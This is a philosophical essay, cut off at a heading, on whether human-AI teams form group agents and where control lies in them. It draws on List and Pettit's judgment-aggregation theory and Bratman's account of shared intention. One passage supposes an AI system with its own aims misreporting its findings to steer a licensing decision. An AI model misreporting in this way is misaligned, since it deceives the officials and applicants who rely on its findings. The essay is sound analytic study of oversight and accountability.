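# Human-AI teams as group agents: shared intention, group agency and distributed cognition

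## The question and the terms it needs

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems working on the same task. When such a team produces a result, philosophers ask who acted and who was in control. They draw on three ideas that philosophers developed before people worked with AI systems, and they disagree about which of them fits human-AI teams. A group agent is a group that itself has beliefs and aims and acts on them. Many philosophers think companies and courts are group agents. Shared intention is whatever makes two agents act together rather than merely side by side. Distributed cognition is the view that people and their devices can do some thinking, such as calculating or remembering, as a single system.

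An office that licenses industrial plants might divide the work between an official and an AI system. It issues a licence if and only if the applicant meets the legal conditions (P) and the plant is safe (Q). The official reads the file against the statute and judges whether P holds. The AI system works through the engineering data and judges whether Q holds. Neither assesses the other's question. If both findings are positive, the office issues the licence, although neither the official nor the AI system need have concluded that the applicant should have one. The question is who decided to issue it.

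There are four possible answers, and each puts control in a different place.

- The official and the AI system form one group agent, and that agent decided. Control over the licence belongs to the pair as a whole and to neither part.
- The official and the AI system are two agents who acted together. Each controls its own contribution, though perhaps not to the same degree.
- The pair is one thinking system, which worked out the result, but it is not an agent. It has no aims of its own, so control lies with the people whose aims it serves.
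- A human decided, and the AI system was an instrument. Control lies entirely on the human side.

If the group-agent answer is right, the licensing pair is a mixed group, meaning a group agent whose members include both humans and AI systems. The answer that two agents act together owes much to Nyholm (2017). In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, he argues that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated form of agency but do not act on their own, because humans initiate, supervise and manage what they do. On his version, the two agents are far from equals. The instrument answer does not settle which human was using the instrument. It might be the official, the manager who bought the system, or the company that built it and can change it overnight.

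Everyone who gives one of these answers can agree on what the official read, what the AI system returned and what the rule was. They disagree about what it takes to be an agent and what it takes to have control.

### What counts as an agent

The usual definition in the literature on group agents comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011). List (2021) states it as three conditions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and it can act on its environment on the basis of both. In List's example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

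Very simple things can meet these conditions. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a robot with a single goal, to put objects on a flat surface upright. It scans a table top for glasses, cups and bottles. When it detects a bottle on its side, it rolls up to it, grasps it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. Pettit counts the robot as an agent. He does not count a sunflower, although it reliably turns to face the sun, because an agent has to keep pursuing its goal through significant changes in its circumstances, and the sunflower adjusts only to the changing angle of the light. The robot only has to be reliable in normal conditions, so it still counts as an agent if it sometimes misjudges where a bottle is in poor lighting or knocks a glass off the table.

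This definition doesn't mention consciousness, language or understanding, so the AI system in the licensing office may well qualify, depending on what sort of system it is. A fixed formula that turns a dozen measurements into a score seems more like the sunflower, while a system that requests missing documents, detects that two pressure readings conflict and reruns its simulation seems more like the robot. List allows that some of the weaker AI systems may be best viewed as advanced tools.

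Other writers set looser or stricter conditions for agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything one can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, so it would arguably count the sunflower as an agent. They find autonomy in all seven definitions, treat it as a matter of degree, and do not require an AI agent to have mental states like a person's. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) sets stricter conditions. It makes agency depend on an intention of one's own, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility, and concludes that AI systems are tools whose purposes come from outside. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports a biological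 version of the same doubt. On that account, an agent must draw its own boundaries and have norms that arise from its own conditions of existence, and current large language models do neither.

Much of the disagreement over the licensing office starts with the definition of an agent. Anyone who adopts one of the demanding definitions has ruled out the answer that two agents act together before looking at the office. List and Pettit's definition has the advantage of leaving all four answers open. It was made for groups as well as individuals, so the same test applies to the official, the AI system and the pair.

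Being an agent in this sense is not enough to make something blameworthy. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, gives the example of a dog that dirties the carpet. Its owner may be annoyed, but most people would not think the dog morally culpable, because dogs cannot grasp moral matters. A minimal agent is an agent that lacks the capacities needed for moral responsibility, as Pettit's robot plainly does. Storrs-Fox notes that many recent authors argue that present AI systems cannot grasp moral matters either, so on their view any of these systems that are agents are minimal agents. List thinks that an artificial system could become a moral agent under certain conditions. If the licensed plant later catches fire, proving that the AI system was an agent would not show that anyone could fairly blame it.

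### What control is

Control is the ability to make a difference to what happens in line with one's own aims. A faulty pressure sensor at the plant can affect whether the licence is issued, but it has no control because it has no aims. The applicant has an aim but no control over the result once the file is in, because they can no longer affect it. Since control requires aims, only agents can have it. On the third answer, the pair thinks but is not an agent, so it cannot have control, however well it reasons.

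*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) requires more than this for control. It defines being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and nobody who wins an honest lottery was in control of winning, because such luck is not reliable. Whether the official is in control depends on the goal. The official can reliably stop a licence by finding against the applicant on P, but cannot reliably get a deserving applicant licensed, since a finding of "not safe" on Q will block the application. The AI system's findings can likewise block a licence but not secure one, though only something with aims could be said to use that power.

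Chin and colleagues also insist on asking who is in control and at what level. Whoever wrote the rule that a licence requires both P and Q controls what a licence requires, which neither the official nor the AI system affects when they deal with a single file. Chin and colleagues' definition also lets the party in control be a person, a group, an AI system or some combination, which may contain smaller parties with goals of their own. So control by the pair would not obviously leave the official with none, and the group-agent answer in the form given above needs an argument that it would.

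The word "agency" has other uses. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of research on human-computer interaction, reserves "agency" for intentionally initiating something and "control" for the operational means of carrying it out. In these terms, a person can have all the agency while an AI system exercises much of the control, so a sentence that sounds like a surrender of human authority may describe only ordinary delegation.

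A claim about what control depends on can also be mistaken for a claim about who has it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes control as "a property of the wider sociotechnical arrangement" and gives good reasons. People who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity, and a person can approve a decision without being able to evaluate it. But these reasons all concern the conditions under which somebody's control is effective. A driver's control of a car depends on the brakes, yet no one concludes that the brakes share in it. Showing that the arrangement itself has control would require showing that it has aims.

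### Tight coupling

The group-agent answer is most tempting when the human and the AI system are tightly coupled. Tight coupling, which comes in degrees, means that each one's next step depends on the other's last step, so neither's contribution can be removed without changing the other's.

Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot for the boiling point of acetone and types the number into a report. The coupling is about as loose as it can be, because the rest of the report would have been the same if she had looked the number up in a handbook. Suppose instead that she and an AI system spend six months writing a safety manual. The system drafts a chapter, and she cuts half of it and changes the order. The system revises the rest to fit and finds a case that her plan for the next chapter doesn't cover, so she changes the plan. After dozens of such rounds, deleting every sentence the system wrote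 would not leave the manual she would have written alone, because she wrote her own sentences in response to the deleted ones.

By this measure, the official and the AI system in the licensing office are loosely coupled. The official would have reached the same finding on P whatever the AI system returned on Q, and only the rule applied at the end joins the two findings. The coupling would be tighter if the official's reading of the statute determined which hazards the AI system examined, and if the system's findings raised new legal questions, such as whether the plant belongs in a stricter category, that sent the official back to the statute. After a few rounds, each finding would depend on the other.

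Tight coupling and group agency are therefore different things, and an argument for one does not establish the other. Members of a company often work in separate buildings on tasks that barely affect each other, yet the company is a candidate for group agency because of how it is organised. Two people moving a piano down a staircase are tightly coupled, but few would say that they form a new agent.

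Coupling does not determine who has control either. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes AI agents that stay coupled to the person they act for. It classes this as delegated agency, in which the agent works under limited authority that the person can revoke. Similarly, the engineer with the manual cannot separate the AI system's share of the text from her own, but she can stop the project whenever she likes.

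### Why the answer matters

Many questions about AI concern whether humans or machines are in charge. Researchers often picture human control as a spectrum from full human control to full AI autonomy, as *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) notes. The same paper quotes Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, under which "natural persons" must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use. On the spectrum, the human loses whatever control the AI system gains. If the group-agent answer is correct, the licensing office does not fit on the spectrum, because the agent in control is the pair made up of the official and the AI system. Asking which of the two is in charge would be a mistake, like asking which of three judges is the court.

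Fourie's typology of agents shows how little room the usual categories leave for a human-AI team. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. An agent is human if it is a human individual or a collective of human individuals, and non-human otherwise. The scheme has a place for a company and for an AI system, but it would class the licensing pair, a civil servant and an AI system, as non-human by default.

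The practical stakes are clearest where a human is present but does little. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) uses the term "Minotaur" for a team in which an AI system drives the working logic while people supervise, handle exceptions or keep a formal override. One of its examples is a hospital where an AI triage system sets the default order of patients and clinicians have limited power to change it. Leaders of such an organisation may believe that human oversight is strong when it is not. Describing the hospital's arrangement as a human with an instrument would overstate the clinicians' control. Describing it as a group agent carries a different danger, because people can avoid answering for a decision by saying "the pair decided". *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) warns that AI systems can mask where control lies: the companies that provide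 them may keep more influence than they publicly acknowledge, while the human operators bear a disproportionate share of responsibility for failures.

Philosophers have only recently taken up mixed human-AI groups directly. List's 2021 paper mostly compares group agents with AI systems as two separate kinds of thing. In July 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI held a workshop at Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, and one of its two themes was whether AI systems could be members of group agents. Storrs-Fox gave the first talk, about whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy.

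## The view that the pair is one group agent

The case for treating the official and the AI system as a single agent rests mostly on a theory that List and Pettit developed for courts, committees and companies. It starts from a puzzle about voting, which is that a group voting on connected questions can contradict itself even if none of its members does. To avoid this, the group sometimes has to adopt a view that most or even all of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group that stays consistent in this way can have a mind of its own, and nothing in the puzzle requires the members to be human.

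### Three judges and a contract

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate the puzzle with a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if a valid contract existed and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges disagree:

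| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority of the judges accepts each of the two grounds for liability, yet a majority also rejects liability, even though no judge has reasoned badly. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions can be inconsistent with each other even when every voter is consistent.

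The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions, but the verdict then depends on which questions it chooses, even though the judges' opinions stay the same. If the judges vote only on liability (a conclusion-based procedure), they find the defendant not liable. If they vote on the contract and the breach and derive the verdict from those votes (a premise-based procedure), they find the defendant liable.

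The trouble arises because different majorities support the two grounds. Judges 1 and 3 find a contract, Judges 2 and 3 find a breach, and only Judge 3 finds both. With more questions, there can be no member who accepts every ground. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these, so all three would vote against the sacrifice. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so a premise-based procedure commits them to a sacrifice that none of them supports.

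The problem can also arise outside courts and statutes. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) gives the general condition: majority voting can fail whenever the questions include three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. In the court case, these are "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable". A cabinet runs the same risk if it votes on whether it can afford a deficit, whether it should spend more on health if it can afford one, and whether it should spend more on health.

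### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is only one way to turn members' judgements into a group's, and List and Pettit asked whether any other would do better. They considered every possible rule that takes each member's judgements as input and returns a set of judgements for the group. The group has at least two members, and its questions include P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q". They wanted the rule to meet these conditions:

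- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which set of views. If two members swapped all their opinions, the group's judgements would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
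- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgements are complete (for every proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of a proposition's supporters matters, so if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. If three members have the judges' pattern of opinions, then P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, and the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, which contradicts "not both P and Q". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", and deductive closure then requires it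 to accept P, which it has not accepted.

For larger groups with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add members in pairs with opposite opinions, which keeps the three counts equal. For groups with an even number, it is enough that half the members accept "P and Q" and half accept its negation, because the group must then accept both or neither.

Giving up anonymity helps less than one might expect, though it seems the easiest condition to drop because many groups listen to some members more than others. From 2006 onwards, Marc Pauly, Martin van Hees, Franz Dietrich and others strengthened the theorem, and in its typical later form the only rule left is a dictatorship, in which the group's judgements are always those of one fixed member. Some versions require the group to judge each proposition on its own but not to treat all propositions alike, and these apply only when the propositions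 have more logical connections than P, Q and "P and Q" do. With just those three, a group could accept a proposition when every member accepted it and otherwise accept its negation. The group would have no dictator and would never contradict itself, but one member's doubt would be enough to make it reject a proposition.

List notes that his general results of this kind need at least three members, but a short argument covers the pair. Write f(1,0) for the pair's answer to any proposition that only the official accepts, and f(0,1) for its answer to any proposition that only the AI system accepts. Systematicity means that the same f applies to every proposition. Suppose the official accepts P and the AI system accepts not-P. The pair must accept exactly one of the two, so exactly one of f(1,0) and f(0,1) is a yes. If it is f(1,0), the official wins every disagreement. If it is f(0,1), the AI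 system does. So a pair that treats all its questions alike is a dictatorship, and this holds without any assumption about anonymity.

### The two-party case

The licensing office avoids dictatorship by having the official decide P (whether the applicant meets the legal conditions) and the AI system decide Q (whether the plant is safe). Suppose that each also has an opinion on the other's question, and that the office ignores these opinions. The official thinks that the applicant meets the legal conditions but that the plant is unsafe. The AI system's analysis supports the claim that the plant is safe, but it has concluded from the applicant's documents that the legal conditions are not met.

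| | P (legal) | Q (safe) | Licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | yes | no | no |
| AI system | no | yes | no |
| Office | yes (the official decides) | yes (the AI system decides) | yes |

Each member alone would refuse the licence, but the office grants it and so reaches a conclusion that neither member holds.

The office gives up the theorem's systematicity condition, because the official's opinion settles P but has no effect on Q. It also gives up anonymity. If the official and the AI system swapped opinions, the official would find against the applicant on P, the AI system would find against the plant on Q, and the office would refuse.

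The office's problem is an instance of a general result. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, considered groups that give certain members the right to settle certain questions, for instance because those members are experts. They found that, under plausible conditions, a group cannot give such rights to two or more members and also guarantee that it will accept whatever all its members accept. Here, both members accept that the conditions for a licence are not all met, but the office accepts that they are.

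The office could avoid this by requiring unanimity on everything. Both members accept "not both P and Q", so the office would refuse the licence. But they disagree about P and about Q, so the office would have no finding on either and could not tell the applicant which condition had failed. This matters because, as List and Pettit stress, many groups have to justify their decisions by principles that outsiders can check. Such a group has a good reason to settle its premises and accept what follows from them.

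The gap between the office and its members may not last, however. If the official regards the AI system as the better judge of engineering, then on learning that it found the plant safe, the official should probably come to think so too, and would then accept both P and Q and favour the licence. The office holds a view that neither member holds only as long as each member keeps its own opinion on the question assigned to the other. This is common enough in human committees, where people go on thinking that a colleague got it wrong. It is less clear how often it happens with an AI system, which may have no settled opinion outside the question it was asked. If each member has no view about the other's question, the office still reaches a conclusion that neither has reached, but it doesn't overrule either of them.

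### From the result to agency

A proponent of the group-agent answer can now argue that the office granted the licence because it judged both that the applicant met the legal conditions and that the plant was safe. Neither the official nor the AI system made that combined judgement. On this argument, somebody must have made it, and only the office is left.

However, a paper form could produce the same result. Suppose the form has one box for the official to tick and one for the AI system, and a clerk is told to stamp "granted" on any form with both boxes ticked. The stamp will sometimes appear when both parties would have refused. Nobody would conclude that the form is an agent, or that some thinker must believe what the stamped form implies, because a conclusion can follow from two parties' findings without anyone having drawn it.

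Pettit requires more of a group agent. According to Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013), he holds that an agent's attitudes should fit the evidence and one another, and that the agent should tend to act on its preferences in line with its beliefs. He thinks agents are better at being agents when they meet these standards robustly, rather than once by luck. A group agent has to notice and correct conflicts among its judgements, and keep doing so as new questions arise.

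List and Pettit give an example of how conflicts build up over time. In January, a political party decides by majority vote to cut taxes if it wins office. In June, it decides the same way to raise defence spending. In September, it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. By then its earlier decisions are on record and limit what it can consistently say, whatever most members think about other spending. The party must either accept the cuts or change one of its earlier commitments. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit describe a simple routine for handling such conflicts, the straw-vote procedure. The group votes on each question as it comes up and compares the result with what it has already decided. If there is a conflict, the members discuss which of the clashing judgements to give up, and it need not be the latest.

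The licensing office, as described so far, has no such routine. Suppose the official finds the applicant's paperwork in order on the assumption that the site will store less than 50 tonnes of solvent, which exempts it from a stricter legal category. The AI system finds the plant safe on the assumption that regular deliveries will keep 80 tonnes on site. Each finding is reasonable given its assumption, but the assumptions cannot both be true. The office accepts both findings, and neither member can notice the conflict because neither reads the other's part of the file. The office will therefore issue the licence, just as the form with two boxes would.

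This would change if the office worked differently. It might have the AI system compare the assumptions behind each pair of findings and send a file back when they clash. The official might review past licences every month, discover that the office passed a certain type of tank in March and failed the same type in June, and reopen one of the two cases. An office that did this reliably would start to resemble Pettit's bottle-lifting robot, which keeps adjusting its movements until the bottle stands upright. The office would also be more tightly coupled, but on this theory the coupling matters because it keeps the office's judgements consistent and its actions directed at its aims.

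A critic could reply that the consistency check could be automated too, and that the office would then be a more elaborate form. Pettit can accept this. He allows that a simple robot is an agent, so he has no reason to deny agency to an organisation because its self-correction is mechanical. But agency in this sense then requires so little that an office can have it without understanding anything about solvents, or about what would happen to the neighbours if the tanks leaked.

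### Whose problem is the inconsistency?

Conflicting majority opinions are not always a problem for a group. Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether it should show Olympic diving in place of one of two regular programmes, *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two of the three want the diving, but only one would drop *Game of Thrones* and only one would drop *Mad Men*. So a majority wants to replace one of the programmes, while majorities want to keep each of them. The station may have trouble with its schedule, but the viewers have only disagreed with one another, not contradicted themselves. Townsend points out that if the three bought the station, the same answers would become a problem for them, because they would have to act together on those answers.

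The pressure to be consistent seems to fall on groups that have a purpose. This could make Pettit's account circular, because it seems that only an agent can have a purpose. As Townsend explains it, Pettit avoids the circularity by starting from purposes that individuals share. Each member intends that they together promote some goal and intends to do their part. Each forms these intentions because they believe that the others have formed similar ones, and all of this is common knowledge among them. These attitudes belong to the individual members, so there is no group agent until the members organise themselves to serve the goal consistently.

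Townsend grants that this explains why the members feel pressure to get organised, but he doubts that it explains how the group responds. If getting organised is something the group does, the group must already be an agent in order to become one. He tentatively suggests that a group's standing as a person depends on how other people treat it as well as on its members' efforts.

Townsend's puzzle is less pressing for the licensing office, because the office didn't organise itself. A legislature wrote its rule, a manager decided who would settle which question, and the official and the AI system took up the roles they were given. But the group-agent view has a different problem if the manager also sets the office's aims and corrects its mistakes, because then the manager is doing the correcting that was supposed to make the office an agent. On Pettit's account, the office would be an agent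 only if enough of that work happened inside it. It may also matter whether the AI system can share a purpose with the official in Pettit's sense, which depends on what kinds of intention an AI system can have.

### The charge of redundancy

Even if an office meets Pettit's conditions, a critic can ask what calling it an agent adds. Pettit himself has raised this objection against Thomas Hobbes, who held that a crowd becomes a single body by authorising some person or assembly to speak and act for it. Pettit calls this view "redundant realism" because one can restate every truth about such a body as a truth about individuals. If the king's word is always the kingdom's word, then "the kingdom has declared war" adds nothing to "the king has declared war".

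Many human-AI teams look like kingdoms of this sort. In one office, the AI system only makes recommendations, and the official accepts the ones that match the official's own judgement. The official's view always prevails, so "the pair refused the licence" just means that the official refused it. In another office, an overworked official signs whatever the AI system returns, so the AI system's view always prevails. Calling the pair a group agent adds nothing in either case. By the two-party argument above, the same is true of any pair that has a complete and consistent set of judgements and handles all its disagreements in the same way.

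The office that divides its questions is a better candidate for group agency, since no member's view always prevails. But the critic can still fully describe what happened without mentioning any beliefs of the office: the official found P, the AI system found Q, and the rule required a licence if both findings were positive. List and Pettit can agree that the members' judgements and the rule together determine what the office concludes. They deny that the members' judgements *about the licence* determine it. The critic can accept that too, and may ask why a new agent is needed to explain a conclusion that the two findings and the rule already explain.

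The critic's description will always work if the rule never changes and nobody reopens a file. It works much less well for an office that corrects itself. Suppose that the office moves a category of question from the official to the AI system after a run of errors, withdraws a licence because of a later finding, and brings in a second engineer when its files start to conflict. Anyone who tracked only the individual findings would need a new description after each change. Someone who assumed that the office was trying to license lawful and safe plants, and that it held certain beliefs about solvent tanks, could go on predicting what it would do. Describing the office as a group agent then provides information that would be laborious to recover from the parts. Self-correction over time therefore answers both the comparison with a checklist and the charge of redundancy, and an office that lacks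 it has a weak answer to either.

The premise-based procedure gives members a reason to misreport their views. The official who thinks the plant unsafe knows that the office will ignore this opinion, but that a negative finding on P would stop the licence. If the official reports that the legal conditions do not hold, the office will refuse the licence on a ground that even the official believes is false. To explain the refusal, an observer would have to look beyond the office's "belief" about P to the official's private belief about Q. An AI system with its own aims about the outcome could do the same. The more often members misreport, the less an observer learns from treating the office's findings as its beliefs, and the more useful the critic's individual-level description becomes.

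### Unity as an achievement

List and Pettit hold that group agents exist in addition to human beings, who are natural persons and agents before they join any group. Rovane (2014) thinks this combination is unstable. In her view, an individual is one agent because it has rational unity, which means roughly that all its beliefs and aims fit together in a single point of view. Rational unity is always a product of effort and will, even in a human being. It can arise across a whole human life, within part of a life, or in a group of human beings.

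Rovane's view makes the group-agent answer easier to believe in one respect. On the ordinary picture, the official is one agent by nature, while the office has to become one. If Rovane is right, the official had to become one too, so nobody can dismiss the office just because its unity is artificial.

Rovane also argues that when a group achieves rational unity, this typically prevents its human members from achieving it across their whole lives, although they may still have it within parts of their lives. List and Pettit would rather avoid this consequence. An engineer who spent six months writing a safety manual with an AI system illustrates it. If she and the system really did form one agent, then on Rovane's view the hours she spent on the manual would belong to the pair's point of view, and the rest of her life would have to be unified without them. If she privately thought a chapter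 was too cautious but wrote it to fit the manual's overall policy, there would be no single point of view from which to call her inconsistent.

Few people would describe an ordinary six months at work like that. They would more naturally say that the engineer was one agent throughout, and that she disagreed with a chapter but had her reasons for writing it anyway. Rovane can reply that most collaborations do not amount to group agency. She contrasts genuine cases with forms of political cooperation, such as those Rousseau and Rawls envisaged, that leave the individuals intact as separate agents. By her standard, a human-AI pair becomes one agent only if somebody works to unify it. A present AI system may contribute by detecting conflicts between chapters, but if all the will to unify comes from the engineer, the resulting unity may well be hers rather than the pair's.

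### Bringing in AI systems

List and Pettit developed their theory for groups of people, but List's 2021 paper on group agency and artificial intelligence gives one reason to expect that it also applies to groups that include an AI system. He draws a parallel between organisations, such as companies, and sophisticated AI systems. Both are non-human, can pursue goals and can affect the social world, so they raise similar questions about who is responsible for what they do and whether they could have rights. He suggests that one could regard a group agent as a kind of AI system that runs on social rather than electronic hardware.

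The parallel supports the idea that agency depends on organisation and not on biology. If so, replacing a human member with an AI system that does the same job should not destroy a group agent. If an AI system took Judge 2's place and returned the same findings, the table for the court would stay the same. The impossibility theorem assumes that members' judgements are consistent. List and Pettit admit that people seldom meet this standard, but they point out that the theorem holds all the more if members are less than perfectly rational. The same point answers the possible objection that a language model falls short of the standard because its answers can shift with the wording of a question.

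Even if a company and an advanced AI system are both agents, it does not follow that they form a further agent together, or that an official and an AI system do. That conclusion also requires an account of the conditions under which the two combine into one agent.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) proposes three. The paper argues that human-machine systems can be genuine collective agents, without any shared consciousness, if they meet these criteria:

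- **Goal alignment.** The parts share a unified set of goals. The paper asks for more than a surface match: the AI system's objectives should fit people's values and long-term interests across many different contexts.
- **Functional complementarity.** The parts contribute different abilities, so that together they can do what neither could do alone. In the paper's main example, a physician contributes ethical judgement and an understanding of the patient's circumstances, while an AI system searches large volumes of scans and records for patterns.
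- **Stable interactivity.** The parts stay coupled over time and keep recalibrating their goals to each other, even when conditions are uncertain.

The paper places such a hybrid between two other kinds of system. A set of trading programs that exchange data but have no common goal contains many agents but is not itself an agent. A human body is one agent, but its cells are not agents. In the hybrid, the whole is an agent and the human part remains one. To avoid "cognitive bloat", in which every website a scholar consults becomes part of an agent, the paper also requires that a component be inseparable from the system's way of processing information and indispensable to it.

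The criteria seem too weak to be sufficient for group agency. A rider and a well-trained horse have complementary abilities and a stable way of interacting. They can also share the goal of clearing a fence, at least in the functional sense that the paper applies to AI systems. That alone hardly makes them a group agent. None of the three criteria includes the ability to detect and repair conflicts among the group's own judgements, which Pettit's account relies on. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* does add, citing List and Pettit, that a hybrid agent should be expected to have consistent beliefs and act coherently on its goals. That expectation supports the claim of agency more than the criteria do.

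The paper's examples raise further doubts. In one, drones and human operators responding to a flood must choose between evacuating civilians and dealing with a fire that threatens nearby buildings. The AI component departs from its preset protocol and puts evacuation first, which the paper takes as a sign of genuine agency. But the AI component is what adapted, so the case may show that the AI system is an agent without showing that the team is. In another, a hiring committee relies on an AI system that learned from biased records. The members stop questioning its ratings, and the outcome is more discriminatory than any of them would have produced alone. The paper calls this a genuinely emergent property of the hybrid. It may well be, but emergence doesn't show that the hybrid is an agent, since traffic jams are also emergent and have no goals.

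The paper does not settle the matter with data, either. It gives hypothetical figures for a diagnostic system (99.5 per cent accuracy, 0.4 per cent false negatives and 0.1 per cent false positives) to illustrate what a hybrid system might achieve. Even real results like these would show only that a physician and an AI system diagnose well together, which is compatible with all four answers to the question of who acted.

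More important for the question of control, the model lets the human participants adjust the AI system's behaviour and keep continuous control over the goals of the whole. This is hard to reconcile with the group-agent answer as the licensing example first presented it, on which control belongs to the pair and to neither part. It also revives the charge of redundancy. If the human sets the goals and can change them at any time, and the AI system's goals have to match, then the hybrid's goals are always the human's. The hybrid might still have beliefs that the human lacks, since the AI system may have worked out things that the physician never considered. But an agent that takes all its goals from one of its members is much closer to Hobbes's kingdom than to Pettit's self-correcting group.

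Storrs-Fox begins with large organisations that many philosophers already accept as group agents, such as the aircraft manufacturer Boeing, and imagines AI systems gradually taking over jobs as engineers, managers and quality inspectors. A sceptic might say that the AI systems never join the group. On this view, the human staff still form a group agent by themselves, and that agent uses the AI systems.

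Storrs-Fox replies that the left-handed members of a university or a company probably do not form a group agent that excludes their right-handed colleagues. They coordinate with one another only as part of the larger organisation, and they have no goals or actions of their own as left-handers. It is hard to see how they would become an agent if AI systems took over all the right-handed members' jobs. Similarly, the human members of a mixed organisation may be scattered across it, each working mainly with AI systems and united only by the organisation as a whole. The mixed group may then be the only group agent. This matters to Storrs-Fox because he wants to know whom one could blame when such an organisation acts badly.

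This is a good argument against the assumption that every mixed organisation must contain a human group agent. He rightly claims only that many possible mixed groups lack one, since some will have a human board that meets, sets policy and could carry on if every AI system vanished. The comparison also assumes that the AI systems are members in the way that right-handed people are. Someone who regards the AI systems as equipment will think that the humans resemble the whole staff of an office full of computers, not just its left-handed members.

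It helps much less with pairs. If the AI system is removed from the licensing office, the official remains, and the official is a single agent who has goals and can act without the larger group. The case for treating a pair as a group agent therefore has to rest on what the two do together. They would have to keep a common set of judgements in order and revise it when it goes wrong, in a way that could not be explained equally well as the work of the human alone.

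## The view that human and AI are two agents acting together

Two strangers can walk side by side along a crowded pavement, each adjusting pace to avoid bumping into the other. Two friends out for a walk might make exactly the same movements, but the friends are walking together and the strangers aren't. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert introduced this example, and theorists of shared intention try to explain the difference. Most of them doubt that the friends form a third agent. If they are right, the official and the AI system in the licensing office could decide a file together without forming a third agent.

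One simple suggestion is that each friend intends that the two of them walk. Butterfill's *Joint Action* gives a case against it. Two sisters getting off a plane tacitly agree to block the aisle to take revenge on a drunken hen party behind them. On another plane, two strangers happen to be standing so that together they block the aisle. Each sees that the other won't move for a while, and each intends that the two of them block it. The strangers have the intentions the suggestion requires, but they are hardly blocking the aisle together in the way the sisters are.

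### Bratman's conditions

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, tries to build shared intention out of the ordinary intentions with which one person organises a trip or a garden. An intention in his sense is part of a plan. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, cannot consistently buy a ticket to Paris for the same days, and should not reopen the question without new information. If two people have intentions of this kind about a joint trip, Bratman thinks the following is enough for them to share an intention to travel together:

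- Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston. "Travel together" means no more here than going on the same plane, because a richer meaning would presuppose the thing he wants to explain.
- Each intends that they get there partly through the other's intention. This excludes someone who plans to take the other to Boston in the boot of a car.
- Each intends that their subplans mesh, so that they can carry out both sets of plans, and that each responds to the other along the way.
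- Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if and only if the other does. Perhaps the trip is no fun alone, or each needs the other's help to board, or they have exchanged promises.
- All this is out in the open between them. In earlier versions, Bratman called it common knowledge.

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, illustrates the condition about subplans with two cooks. One wants to deglaze a pan with water, and the other secretly swaps the water for wine. Both have helped make dinner, but the first cook has not done it the way she planned. The cooks need not agree about the pan in advance, but they must be willing to settle the disagreement by discussion or bargaining.

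Given these conditions, ordinary rationality makes people cooperate. Suppose one traveller notices that the other cannot manage the luggage. She intends that they both get to Boston, and the other must board for that to happen, so she would be inconsistent if she refused to help. She need not be kind or have promised anything. The two may also have different reasons for going. Differing reasons alone would therefore not prevent an official who cares about safety and an AI system that pursues a target set by its maker from acting together.

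Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient. A human-AI pair that failed them might still act together in some other way.

### When one party is in charge

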